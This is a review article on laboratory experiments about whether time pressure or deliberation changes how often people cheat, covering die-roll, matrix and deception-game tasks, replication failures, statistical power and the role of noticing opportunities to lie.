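# Does time to think make people cheat more or less? Experiments on deliberation and honesty, and what they suggest about reasoning models

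## What are the rival predictions, and how do experiments test them?

Psychologists and economists have run experiments for more than a decade on whether people cheat more when they decide quickly or when they have time to think, but they have not settled the question. Braut and Piovesan (2026), in *Under pressure*, still ask whether instinct or deliberate choice drives most dishonest acts. Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, give the example of a customer who pays for a $3 coffee with a $5 note. The cashier mistakes it for a $20 note and hands back $17 instead of $2. Other customers are waiting, so the customer has only a moment to choose between pointing out the mistake and keeping the extra $15. More time might help the customer do the right thing, or it might let them see how easy the money is to keep.

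The experiments draw on dual-process theory, a family of models in which human decisions come from two modes of thinking. Intuition (System 1, in the terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman) is fast and takes little effort but adapts poorly to new circumstances. Deliberation (System 2) is slow and effortful but more flexible. The theory implies that people who cannot deliberate will fall back on intuition, but it leaves open whether the intuitive response to a temptation is honest. Any prediction about cheating therefore needs a further claim about people's first impulse.

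### The Will account and the Grace account

According to the Will account, people's first impulse is to take the money, and honesty requires the same kind of self-control as turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. According to the Grace account, honesty is the first response and cheating takes thought. One argument for Grace is that lying takes more work than telling the truth, because a liar has to hold back the truth, which is already in mind, and make up something else.

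The two labels go back to Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*. They used Grace to mean that honest people feel no temptation and so have nothing to resist. Later researchers changed the meaning slightly, to say that people have an honest impulse they must override to cheat. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, follow this later usage and present the two accounts as opposite views of whether people are honest or dishonest by default.

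Experimenters can test these accounts by cutting people's thinking time. This should increase cheating if the first impulse is selfish, and reduce it if the first impulse is honest and cheating takes thought. But if honest people simply feel no temptation, a deadline should leave them just as honest. When Greene and Paxton asked members of the public which account was more plausible, most favoured Will.

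Without limiting anyone's time, Greene and Paxton measured how long honest participants took to accept a loss they could have avoided by lying, and compared this with losses that no lie could have prevented. The Will account predicts that people take longer to accept the avoidable losses, because resisting temptation takes time, while the Grace account, in its strongest form, predicts no difference. Response times are hard to interpret, however, because a slow answer may come from resisting the temptation, weighing up whether to lie, or working out what lie to tell. Randomly assigning people to a short or a long decision time gives stronger evidence, since any reliable difference between the groups must come from the treatment.

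Even then, the result may fit more than one explanation. Some people may need a moment to notice that they could cheat. Others may use the time to find a self-serving justification, a reason that lets them break a rule for gain and still feel honest. In both cases, more time would lead to more cheating, as the Grace account predicts, even though nobody had to overcome an honest impulse. Finding no difference is also hard to interpret. People with honest impulses and people with selfish ones may cancel each other out in the same sample, or the deadline may have failed to stop anyone from thinking.

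### Tasks that tempt people to cheat

To study cheating in the laboratory, experimenters need to offer real money for it and convince participants that nobody will catch them. One widely used design is the private die roll in *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), which came at the end of unrelated experiments in Zurich. Each participant received a die and read on a screen that the first roll would set their pay for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Participants rolled, memorised the number, rolled again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, and then typed in the first result. The experimenters stayed out of the room, and because of the extra rolls, a mismatch between the die on the desk and the report would not prove a lie.

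In the die-under-cup task, a later version, participants roll the die under a paper cup and earn $1 for reporting a 1, $2 for a 2 and so on up to $6. Researchers vary the number of rolls, as Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) describe in *The science of honesty*. Some participants roll once. Others roll three times, though only the first roll counts for pay, so they may see a higher number that they could report instead.

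In all these versions only the participant sees the roll, so researchers can't tell whether any one person who reports the best number is lying. They can detect cheating only across a group, because honest reports would spread evenly over the six numbers. Coin-toss tasks work the same way, but with only two possible reports they leave no room for a small lie, such as claiming a 4 after rolling a 2.

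Repeating the task many times gives some evidence about individuals. Greene and Paxton told participants that they were studying paranormal abilities, then had them privately predict computerised coin flips and report whether they had been right. Honest guessers should be right about half the time. The researchers classed 14 of their 35 participants as dishonest because each claimed to be right at least 69% of the time, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand cases. They could not tell which of a person's claims were false, and someone who cheated only occasionally would not have been classed as dishonest.

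Other experiments use self-scored puzzles, where payment depends on skill rather than luck. The usual version is the matrix task, described in *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019). Each puzzle is a grid of twelve numbers such as 4.56, and participants look for the two that add up to exactly 10.00. Most people run out of time before solving every grid. They then count their solutions and pay themselves, for example, a dollar for each. In one form of the task, the experimenter marks the answers of a second group, and the gap between the two groups' averages estimates cheating in the group that marked its own. In another, a hidden code links each worksheet to its claim, so the experimenter can compare the two person by person. A false claim is not always a lie, though. As Gerlach and colleagues point out, participants may miscount their solutions or wrongly believe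 that they have found a pair. They may also want to look competent, not just to earn more money.

In deception games, also known as sender-receiver games, one participant sends a message to another about which of two options pays the receiver more. Suppose that option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. The sender knows these amounts but the receiver does not. The sender says either that A pays the receiver more, which is true, or that B does, which is false. The receiver then picks the option that determines both players' earnings. Because the experimenter knows the payoffs, they can identify each false message, but they cannot see the intention behind a true one. Some senders expect the receiver to distrust them, so they tell the truth in the hope that it will mislead. Gerlach and colleagues count this behaviour as honest, which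 is defensible for a measure of false statements but less so for a measure of the wish to deceive.

Deception games also differ from the other tasks in that a successful lie takes money from another participant. When people inflate a die roll or a puzzle score, the money normally comes out of a research budget, so the victim is abstract.

Speer and colleagues designed their spot-the-difference task to observe cheating one decision at a time. Participants saw pairs of pictures and were told that each pair contained three differences. They earned a reward whenever they reported finding all three, and they did not have to point them out. Some pairs contained only one or two differences, so the experimenters knew that any claim to have found three on those pairs was false. Participants did not know that the experimenters could tell. They believed the study was about visual search for marketing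 purposes, and none mentioned dishonesty when asked afterwards what it was about. Honest error is harder to rule out. Participants made more false claims on pairs with two differences than on pairs with one, which may mean that people prefer small lies, but the same pattern would appear if they sincerely thought they had seen a third difference.

Researchers often call all this behaviour lying or cheating, but the tasks involve different kinds of misconduct. A sender who recommends the wrong option tells a plain lie, as does a participant who reports a die number that never came up. Someone who reports the second roll instead of the first also makes a false report, but may see it as bending a rule about which roll counts, because the number did come up. In one of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's treatments, participants took their winnings from an envelope of coins and returned the rest in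 another, sealed envelope. Taking too many coins broke the rule without any false statement, like keeping the extra change in the coffee shop.

Other tasks let people interpret unclear evidence in their own favour. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, showed people a square with red dots on both sides of a diagonal and asked which side had more. The honest answer sometimes clearly conflicted with the profitable one, but at other times the dots were ambiguous, and a participant could lean towards the profitable answer without being sure it was wrong.

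These differences change the likely effect of a deadline. The argument that lies take effort to make up applies best when a cheater has to produce a false statement, and poorly when someone just keeps quiet about an overpayment. The chance to cheat is also more obvious in a deception game, which presents the false message as an option, than in a die-roll task, where participants first have to realise that they can give a false report. A deadline could therefore have opposite effects in two tasks even if people had the same attitude to honesty in both.

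### Estimating how many people lied

When experimenters cannot see individual lies, they estimate the share of liars from the reports of the whole group. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, explain the usual formula and its weaknesses. Let *p* be the probability of the favourable outcome if everyone is honest, and let *r* be the share of participants who report it. Some of these reports come from the share *p* who really had the favourable outcome. The rest come from people who had a bad outcome and lied about it. If *L* is the share of liars among those with a bad outcome, then

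*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *L*, and therefore *L* = (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, 35% of the 389 first-time participants reported the number that paid the most. If everyone had been honest, about one in six, or 16.7%, would have reported it. The formula gives (0.35 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167), which is 22%. Out of 100 participants, about 17 would have rolled the best number and 83 would not. Since 35 reported it, about 18 of the 83 must have lied. The 22% is the share of liars among those who had a reason to lie, whereas the share in the whole group is about 18%.

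The estimate also depends on which outcomes count as favourable. Another 27% of participants reported the second-best number, again well above one in six. If both of the top two numbers count as favourable, *p* becomes one third, *r* becomes 62%, and the estimate rises to 43%. The increase reflects people who lied without claiming the maximum. At the other end, 6.4% of participants reported the roll that paid nothing. Everyone had a one in six chance of rolling that number, so the share of people who would have reported any roll truthfully was at most six times 6.4%, or about 39%.

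The formula assumes that nobody lies to their own disadvantage and that exactly the expected share of participants had the favourable outcome. The first assumption appears to be nearly true. Garbarino and colleagues cite an experiment with a die that secretly transmitted each roll, in which people reported too low a number in only 9 of 2,880 cases. The second is rarely true of any particular sample. If 60 out of 100 people report heads, the formula implies that 20% of those who tossed tails lied. But the coins may not have landed heads exactly 50 times. When Garbarino and colleagues allow for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 34%. With 57 reports of heads, the interval includes zero.

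The uncertainty grows when researchers compare two groups, such as one with a deadline and one without, because both estimates contain this kind of error. In a private die-roll experiment with 50 people per group, researchers can miss even a fairly large effect of time pressure, and luck with the dice can look like an effect when there is none.

### Making people rely on intuition

A deadline is one of several ways to limit deliberation. Köbis and colleagues collected 73 studies that tried to push people towards intuition before or during a temptation to cheat, and sorted them into five types.

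| Method | What happens in the intuitive condition | Typical comparison | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Participants must answer within a short deadline | A long deadline, or none | 14 |
| Memory load | Participants keep a seven-digit number in mind while deciding | A three-digit number | 7 |
| Depletion | Participants first do a tiring task, or go without sleep or food | No such strain | 30 |
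| Priming | Participants recall a time when they relied on intuition, or an emotion that goes with it | No such prompt | 11 |
| Language | Participants decide in their native language | A foreign language | 11 |

These methods have less in common than their shared label suggests. Memory load competes for attention at the moment of decision. Depletion comes earlier, and when it takes the form of a tiring task, it relies on the idea of ego depletion, that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task. That idea is now disputed, and Shalvi and colleagues urge caution about the evidence that depends on it. Priming only suggests a way of deciding, without changing people's time or mental capacity. In the language studies, the supposedly intuitive participants are in their normal state, and the comparison group faces something unusual. Some experimenters combine methods. *Intuition or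 Deliberation?*, an experiment with adolescents, used a memory load and a time limit together with the spot-the-difference task. Combining methods may suppress deliberation more effectively, but the results cannot show which method had the effect.

Experiments can reduce thinking time with a deadline or add to it with a forced delay, in which participants must wait before answering. How much each changes depends on how long people would take if left alone, so the two are not always mirror images, though researchers sometimes treat them that way. If most people report a die roll after five seconds, a ten-second deadline would make almost no difference to them, while a compulsory one-minute wait might. If people normally thought about the choice for a minute, the deadline would matter a great deal and the wait very little.

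An experiment that compares only a deadline with a forced delay cannot show whether haste or waiting changed people's behaviour. Separating the two requires a third group that can answer whenever it likes. The treatments can also have side effects. A deadline may cause stress and careless mistakes, or leave people too little time to understand the instructions. A forced delay may bore people or make them suspect that the experimenter expects a particular answer, and they may not spend the time thinking about the choice.

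Köbis and colleagues included studies that compared an intuitive condition with a control condition, but left out those that compared a control condition with extra deliberation. Apart from the language studies, their collection therefore mostly concerns what happens when people think less than they normally would, and offers little evidence on what happens when they think more.

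## Does time pressure increase cheating on a private die roll?

Two small experiments suggested that it does. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die in private. Those with a short deadline reported higher numbers than those with unlimited time. Larger studies since then have mostly found no such difference.

### The 2012 experiments

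In the first experiment, 76 first-year students sat in separate cubicles and read the rules of a die-under-cup task on a screen. They had to roll the die three times, look at each result through a small hole in the cup, and type in the number from the first roll. Each point on the die was worth 10 Israeli shekels, or about $2.50, so a student who rolled a 1 and reported a 6 could gain about $12.50. The experimenters said they would pay only some of the students, picked at random.

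A timer started when the student pressed a "go" button. One group had 20 seconds to make all three rolls and type in a number, while the other group could take as long as it liked. The researchers excluded four students who missed the deadline, leaving 72. The students with a deadline took 10.8 seconds on average and reported a mean of 4.56. Those without one took 23.1 seconds and reported a mean of 3.87. Honest reports would average 3.5, so both groups seem to have cheated, and the hurried group seems to have cheated more.

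In the second experiment, 74 first-year students rolled the die only once. The hurried students had 8 seconds to answer, and the researchers again dropped those who missed the deadline, this time two people. The hurried students took 4.6 seconds on average, and their reported rolls averaged 4.38. The others took 10.3 seconds, and their reported rolls averaged 3.42 and were spread over the six numbers about as evenly as honest reports would be.

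A hurried student might also report the wrong number by mistake. To test this, Shalvi and colleagues gave two more groups of 13 students the same deadlines but paid them for remembering the first roll correctly, then lifted the cup to check their answers. Twelve of the 13 were right in the three-roll version and all 13 in the one-roll version. Honest mistakes would also be about as likely to lower a report as to raise it, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the higher means.

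The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, as in the Will account, and that they can restrain this impulse when they have time. They added that people restrain themselves less when they have an excuse, such as a higher number on a later roll. This would explain why students with unlimited time cheated when they rolled three times but not when they rolled once.

The claim about excuses has weaker support than the claim about time, because it relies on comparing two separate experiments, and students weren't randomly assigned to one roll or three. The mean report was 0.45 higher with three rolls than with one among students with unlimited time, and 0.18 higher among hurried students. With only 72 people in each experiment, the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

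### Inventing a number or reporting the best roll

With three rolls, people can cheat by inventing a 6 or by reporting the highest number they saw. These two methods produce different patterns in the reported numbers.

If everyone reported the highest of their three rolls, 42% would report a 6, because the chance that none of the three is a 6 is (5/6)³, or 58%. Another 28% would report a 5, 17% a 4, 9% a 3, 3% a 2 and 0.5% a 1. The mean report would be 4.96, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed the maximum.

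The share of 5s helps distinguish the two kinds of cheating. If some people invent a 6 and the rest are honest, no more than about one in six people will report a 5. If people report the best of three rolls, the share of 5s rises towards 28%. In an earlier experiment from 2011, Shalvi and other colleagues found reports resembling this best-of-three pattern.

The mean alone is less informative because it doesn't show how students cheated. In the three-roll experiment of 2012, the hurried group's mean of 4.56 is what one would expect if 73% of the students reported their best roll and the rest were honest, or if 42% claimed a 6 whatever they rolled and the rest were honest. For the group with unlimited time, the corresponding figures are 25% and 15%. The deadline may therefore have led more students to invent a number, or more students to use a number they had seen.

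Participants who roll only once can't report a number from another roll. The higher numbers reported by the hurried one-roll group therefore looked like stronger evidence of an impulse to lie, and other researchers chose this experiment to repeat.

### Two larger replications

In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) repeated the one-roll experiment twice. They preregistered both attempts, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. They used the same procedure and materials as the original, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*.

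The first replication had 428 participants, about six times as many as the 2012 original, and time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlation between having a deadline and the number reported was .05, compared with about .27 implied by the original's means and standard deviations. A correlation of .05 corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2 points between the two groups' average reported rolls, whereas the original gap was 0.96.

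The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor of 16.06 in favour of no effect. This means the data were about 16 times as likely if the deadline made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis that it increased cheating. The figure depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. It is good evidence against a sizeable effect, but it can't rule out a very small one, because a very small effect and no effect predict almost the same data.

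Unlike the original study, the first replication tested large numbers of people at once. In a crowd, participants might worry that their neighbours could see the roll, or the noise might distract them. If this made everyone more careful, neither group would cheat much, even under a deadline.

Van der Cruyssen and colleagues therefore ran the second replication in small groups, with 297 participants. Again, time pressure did not increase cheating (correlation .03, Bayes factor 9.59 in favour of no effect), so mass testing is unlikely to explain the first replication's result. The researchers left open whether some other difference between the original students and the later ones might matter. They concluded that the 2012 study may have overestimated both the effect and how far it applies outside the original setting.

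### How large an effect could each study detect?

Bruno Verschuere, who co-wrote the replication, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020) that the earlier studies offered too little statistical certainty, partly because their samples were small. Small samples reduce statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

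The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that reports have a standard deviation of 1.71, which is the figure for a fair die. The second is that liars always report a 6, whatever they roll. Let *n* be the number of people in each group. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest difference in means that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately

2.8 × 1.71 × √(2/*n*).

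The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With 36 people per group, assuming an even split of the 72 in each 2012 experiment, the formula gives a detectable difference of 1.13 points on the die. An honest person reports 3.5 on average and a full liar reports 6, so each full liar adds 2.5 points. Dividing 1.13 by 2.5 gives 0.45, so the deadline would have to raise the share of full liars by about 45 percentage points, for example from 10% to 55%, for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 214 people per group, an even split of the first replication's sample, the detectable difference falls to 0.46 points on the die, or about 18 percentage points in the share of full liars.

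Smaller lies are even harder to detect. Someone who reports the best of three rolls adds only 1.46 points on average, so with 36 people per group, the share of people doing this would have to rise by about 77 percentage points to be detected. These figures are approximate because cheating also changes the spread of the reports, and standard deviations in the 2012 experiments ranged from 1.48 to 1.84.

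Low power also makes a positive result less trustworthy. If a deadline truly raised the share of full liars by 18 percentage points, an experiment with 36 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The observed gap would have to be about 0.8 points on the die to reach significance, while the true gap would be 0.46. Small studies that reach significance therefore tend to exaggerate the effect, and if journals prefer significant results, people read the exaggerated estimates.

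In the original one-roll experiment, the means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight effect to a very large one. For the three-roll experiment, the interval runs from just below zero to 1.4. Shalvi and colleagues compared the ranks of the reports instead of their means, and both experiments gave p-values only slightly below 0.05.

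### Later experiments with a deadline

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues also pointed out, in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (2013), that people in a die-under-cup task can decide what to report before they roll. In the 2012 three-roll experiment, the timer started only after the students had read the rules, so anyone who wanted to claim a 6 could have decided to before the clock began. The original researchers, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, replied in *Honesty requires time* (2013) that if the students had done this, the deadline would not have affected their reports, but it did. This is a fair answer to the idea that everyone decided in advance, but some may still have done so, and the reply is weaker now that the deadline's effect has failed to replicate.

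Kandul and Naguleswaran (2019), in *Lying under self-control depletion and time pressure*, recruited people online to roll a virtual die for a bonus of up to 25 cents. They made it harder to plan ahead by showing participants how much each number paid only after the roll. Some participants then had 12 seconds to report, while others had no limit. Half of the participants had also done a tiring task beforehand, naming the colour of words that spelled out a different colour.

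Among the 827 people in the analysis, the mean report was about 4.0 without a deadline and 3.9 with one. Both are above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so some people cheated, but the deadline did not increase cheating. The tiring task did not change the means either. When the researchers looked at low and medium numbers separately, they found signs that tired people with a deadline were more truthful, but they called this effect weak.

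About 16% of the people with a deadline failed to report in time, which could bias the comparison if slow and quick people differ in honesty. Kandul and Naguleswaran checked this in the group with no time limit, where people who took more than 12 seconds reported a mean of 3.90, close to the group's overall mean of 4.04. A more serious problem is that 56% of that group answered within 12 seconds anyway, so the deadline probably gave more than half of the participants as much time as they would have taken without it.

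Hausladen and Nikolaychuk (2024), in *Color me honest!*, were also concerned that participants could plan ahead. With an ordinary die, people can guess that a 6 pays the most and report it without looking at their roll. The researchers therefore gave some participants a die with a different colour on each side. Participants reported their roll by clicking one of six buttons arranged in a ring, each of which showed its payoff only when the cursor was over it. They rolled with a dice tower, which tumbles the die on its way down, instead of a cup, so that they couldn't gain time by shaking for longer. Participants under time pressure were told only that their limit was between 6 and 12 seconds.

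The experiment had 229 participants in four groups of 55 to 58. With the ordinary die, people under time pressure gave higher reports (p = .062). A difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the deadline had no effect, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but Hausladen and Nikolaychuk present it as an increase in dishonesty. They found no effect of time pressure with the coloured die. People with no deadline tended to give more profitable reports with the coloured die than with the ordinary one (p = .085). The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar die makes people curious about the other options, or that lying about a colour feels less wrong than lying about a number.

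Hausladen and Nikolaychuk also tracked the cursor, which let them study individual decisions. They assumed that the first button a participant visited matched the real roll. They therefore counted participants as honest if they clicked that button, even after looking at others, and as dishonest if they clicked one that paid more. The first buttons visited were spread evenly over the six outcomes, as real rolls would be, which supports the assumption. But the spread would also be even if people moved to a random button first.

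Participants who looked around and then returned to their first button had waited longest before moving the cursor. The researchers take this delay as a sign of inner conflict and conclude that honesty takes more effort than outright lying, which would support the Will account. However, the people they classed as dishonest were no faster or slower than everyone else, and the delay may have other causes. The researchers mention that a quick start might only show that someone was concentrating on the task. The cursor data usefully supplement group averages, but they are weak evidence about people's first impulse.

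*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger, online version of the 2012 three-roll design, with 764 people. Some of them believed that their cheating would cost another participant money. The study found no significant effect of a 13-second deadline on cheating.

### A day to think it over

All these experiments compare a deadline with no deadline, and people with no deadline still answer within seconds. Honesty may need much more time than that. *Allowing for Reflection Time does not Change Behavior* (Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose immediately with people who had an extra day to decide, using cheating games and dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. The extra day did not change behaviour in either type of game.

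The people who chose immediately did not face the pressure of a few-second time limit, so the experiment does not test the effect of haste. Many of those given an extra day may also have decided at once and not thought about it again.

### What the die-roll evidence supports

The table shows the same power calculation for the main deadline experiments. The last column gives the smallest rise in the share of full liars that each experiment could detect with 80% power.

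| Experiment | People compared | Reports under time pressure | Detectable rise in full liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalvi and colleagues, three rolls | 72 | 0.69 points higher | 45 percentage points |
| Shalvi and colleagues, one roll | 72 | 0.96 points higher | 45 percentage points |
| Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, mass testing | 428 | No increase | 18 percentage points |
| Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, small groups | 297 | No increase | 22 percentage points |
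| Kandul and Naguleswaran | 827 | No significant difference | 13 percentage points |
| Hausladen and Nikolaychuk, ordinary die | About 115 | Higher, but p = .062 | 36 percentage points |
| Hausladen and Nikolaychuk, coloured die | About 115 | No difference | 36 percentage points |

Only the smallest comparisons found more cheating under time pressure, and the largest found no increase. This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one found in 2012. A deadline might still raise or lower the share of full liars by several percentage points, a change that even the larger studies would probably miss.

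These results remove much of the support that the die-roll task once gave the Will account, but they do not establish the Grace account, since none of these experiments found that a deadline reduced cheating. The University of Amsterdam presented the replications as refuting the idea that people instinctively cheat and as underlining a preference for honesty. The replications do not refute that idea, because opposite impulses in different people could still be cancelling out. People may prefer honesty, since most participants do seem to report honestly, but they do so with or without a deadline, so this reveals little about which response comes first.

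A deadline may also do little to block deliberation in the die-roll task. People can lie by reporting a single digit, most versions explain the payoffs before the clock starts, and many people with no deadline answer within the same time limit anyway. A deadline is more likely to matter when people learn only after the clock starts that they could gain by cheating.

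## When do people need time in order to cheat?

To cheat knowingly, a person has to notice that cheating is possible and then decide to do it. A deadline can reduce the share of people who notice, because they are still working out what the task is. It can also change how likely those who do notice are to cheat. The Will and Grace accounts are about that decision, but most experiments measure only the overall share of people who cheat, which depends on both steps.

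People who don't notice a chance to cheat can look honest or dishonest, depending on the task. Someone asked to report a number will normally give the true one, because it is in front of them, and so will look honest. The coffee shop customer who doesn't notice the extra $15 will keep it and look dishonest. In the reporting tasks described here, extra time to notice the chance can therefore only increase cheating.

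### A reporting task that came as a surprise

Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017), in *Deception under Time Pressure*, designed an experiment in which nobody could plan a lie in advance. They tested 411 people in Munich, most of them students. Each person sat in a private cubicle and spun a computerised wheel of fortune, which gave an income of €4 (80% chance) or €10 (20% chance). Participants did not yet know that they would have to report the result. A new screen then told them to report their income by clicking one of two buttons, and that only the report would determine their pay. Anyone who had drawn €4 could gain €6 by reporting €10.

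One group had eight seconds to click, and the other had to wait 60 seconds before answering. The researchers chose eight seconds after pilot sessions in which two thirds of participants missed a six-second limit and a ten-second limit constrained nobody. The deadline was therefore much tighter than those in most die-roll experiments. The computer recorded each true income, so the researchers could identify every false report.

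The comparison covered the 305 people who had drawn the low income and answered in time. Of those who had waited, 35% falsely reported the high income, compared with 23% of those under time pressure (p = .02). Among those under time pressure, false reports took 5.88 seconds on average and true ones 5.36. This fits the idea that cheating involves an extra step, though response times are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

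Another 32 hurried people missed the deadline and were excluded from the analysis. If they were slow because they were considering a lie, leaving them out would make the hurried group look more honest than it was. But even if all 32 had drawn the low income and half would have lied, the hurried group's lying rate would rise only to about 27%.

### Did the deadline affect noticing or deciding?

Right after the main task, Konrad and colleagues asked participants whether they had been aware that they were free to choose the answer that served them best. About 65% of those who had waited said yes, compared with 40% of those who had hurried. Among the people who said yes, the share who had lied was almost the same after the wait (47%) as under time pressure (49%). The researchers concluded that time helps people notice the opportunity to lie but does not affect what they decide once they notice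 it.

Multiplying the share of people who were aware of the opportunity to cheat by the share of those who took it gives 31% (0.65 × 0.47) for the group that waited and 20% (0.40 × 0.49) for the group that hurried. The few remaining percentage points come from people who made a false report but said they had not been aware of the opportunity. In the researchers' regression, the difference in awareness accounts for about 10 points of the 12-percentage-point gap between the groups.

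Different traits predicted who noticed the opportunity to cheat and who lied after noticing it. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three puzzles, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. People who solved all three were about 25 percentage points more likely to notice the opportunity than people who solved none, but among those who noticed, good solvers were no more likely to lie. Scores on a questionnaire measuring Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain, did not predict who noticed, but they did predict who lied after noticing.

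The evidence that time helps people notice a chance to cheat is stronger than the evidence on how time affects their decision once they have noticed. Konrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to a deadline or a wait, but they could not randomly assign who noticed. The 40% who noticed within eight seconds may differ from the 65% who noticed within a minute. If quick noticers tend to be people who look out for chances to cheat, the deadline could have made them more honest and the two groups' lying rates could still have come out equal. The comparison is also small, with about 75 people in each group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14 percentage points less lying under time pressure to 18 points more.

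Answers to the awareness question may also be unreliable. A participant who saw the other button but considered it off limits might deny having been "completely free to choose". More than one in ten of those who made a false report said they had not been aware that they could, so some answers must be wrong or some false reports accidental. But people who had drawn €10, who had nothing to gain from lying and no reason to hide what they had noticed, showed a similar gap, with 61% aware after the wait and 43% under time pressure.

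After a 60-second break, the hurried group could then revise their reports, and the share of false ones rose from 23% to 49%. Almost everyone who had lied lied again, while 36% of those who had told the truth switched to lying. Switching was most common, at 62%, among truthful people who said they had become aware of the opportunity to cheat only by the second report, which supports the idea that noticing it matters. But 22% of the truthful people who had been aware from the start also switched, so something else changed decisions too. It may have been the offer to revise rather than the extra time. The final rate of 49% is well above the 35% among people who waited a minute before their only report, which suggests that the offer worked as a hint.

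In *Separating Will from Grace*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Piovesan (2013) tested more directly whether noticing the chance to cheat makes people cheat. Participants tossed a coin in private and were paid only if they reported white. Some of the report sheets suggested that cheating was an option. The suggestion made women more likely to cheat but did not affect men, and the researchers argue that men were already aware of the option. Because the experimenters controlled who received the suggestion, this is better evidence that awareness causes cheating, although a printed hint may also make cheating seem acceptable.

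Konrad and colleagues describe honesty as the automatic response, but their results support this only in a limited sense, because many of the honest people had not thought of an alternative. Their practical advice does not depend on calling honesty automatic. They suggest that hiding an opportunity to cheat may prevent more cheating than warning people against it, since people who are warned also learn that the opportunity exists.

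### Deception games with a five-second limit

Noticing the chance to cheat cannot explain the next result. For *Does the truth come naturally*, Capraro (2016) recruited 1,013 Americans online to play a simplified deception game. The software assigned each participant to Group 1 or Group 2, and they then had to type in their group number. If they told the truth, they and another participant earned 10 cents each. If they lied, they earned 20 cents and the other participant earned 9. Some had to answer within 5 seconds, while others had to think carefully for at least 30 seconds first.

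In Capraro's study, 43.3% of participants lied under time pressure, compared with 55.8% after a delay. He ran it in three sessions over about a year, and the gap was between 11 and 13 percentage points each time. Confusion among the hurried participants is a poor explanation for the gap, because random typing would push their share of lies towards 50%, and it was significantly lower than that.

Before the clock started, participants had to say which message would earn them the most, and anyone who answered wrong had to leave the study. The remaining participants therefore all knew that lying paid, but they didn't learn their group number until the decision screen appeared. Capraro argues that hurried people had no time to work out which number was the profitable one, so they fell back on a habit of telling the truth. According to this theory, the social heuristics hypothesis, people form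 the habit because they mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly, and honesty benefits them in the long run. They then carry it into one-off situations until they have time to think. But participants had very little to work out, because anyone who wanted to lie could decide in advance to type whichever number was not on the screen.

Hurried people might also copy the number in front of them, which in this game was always the honest answer. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) tested this with 1,389 people in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*. Half saw their own group number, as before, and half saw their partner's, so that copying it would be a lie. The researchers also changed the payoffs. In the earlier game, a lie raised the players' combined earnings from 20 to 29 cents and cost the partner only a cent, so some people may have lied to increase the total. In the new game,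 a lie gave the liar 15 cents and the partner 5, which left the total at 20.

| Number on the screen | Lied under time pressure | Lied after a delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 34.5% | 43.2% | 8.7 points (p = .017) |
| Partner's | 27.5% | 30.3% | 2.8 points (p = .415) |

Time pressure did not increase lying in the second row, as it would have if it only made people copy, so copying can be at most part of the explanation. Suppose haste makes people more honest by *h* points and more likely to copy by *c* points. The two effects add up when the participant's own number is on the screen and oppose each other when the partner's is, so *h* + *c* = 8.7 and *h* − *c* = 2.8. This gives about 6 points for honesty and 3 for copying. These estimates are rough, and the difference between the rows is not statistically significant (p = .241), so the copying effect may be zero.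 Capraro and colleagues suggest that the gap may also be smaller in the second row because people who see their partner's number need an extra step to find the lie, and those people did take longer to answer.

The time limit was also not strict, since the software accepted late answers. Only 8.4% of the hurried group answered within five seconds, and the group's average was 10.5 seconds. Neither game included a group that could answer at its own pace, so the gap could come from the waiting rather than the hurry. Telling people to think carefully about a question as simple as "which group are you in?" might itself suggest that the obvious answer is not the best one.

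People in a hurry may also answer honestly because honesty looks good, rather than because it is their first impulse. *Rushing towards virtue* tested 1,500 Americans with a questionnaire that measured how flatteringly people present themselves. Those who had to answer quickly gave more socially desirable answers than those who answered slowly. If hurried people give whatever answer looks good, they will tell the truth in a deception game, but they may also exaggerate their virtues.

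### A contrary result from Peru

*Honesty on Trial* (Galarza Arellano, Barandiarán and Mejía, 2024) used a similar game with 420 students at two universities in Lima. The students lied in 53.5% of decisions after a delay, slightly less than the 56.8% under time pressure. Each student played six rounds, with a new partner each time, and both players reported their group. A liar always earned 90 points, while an honest player earned 60 if the partner was honest too and 30 if the partner lied.

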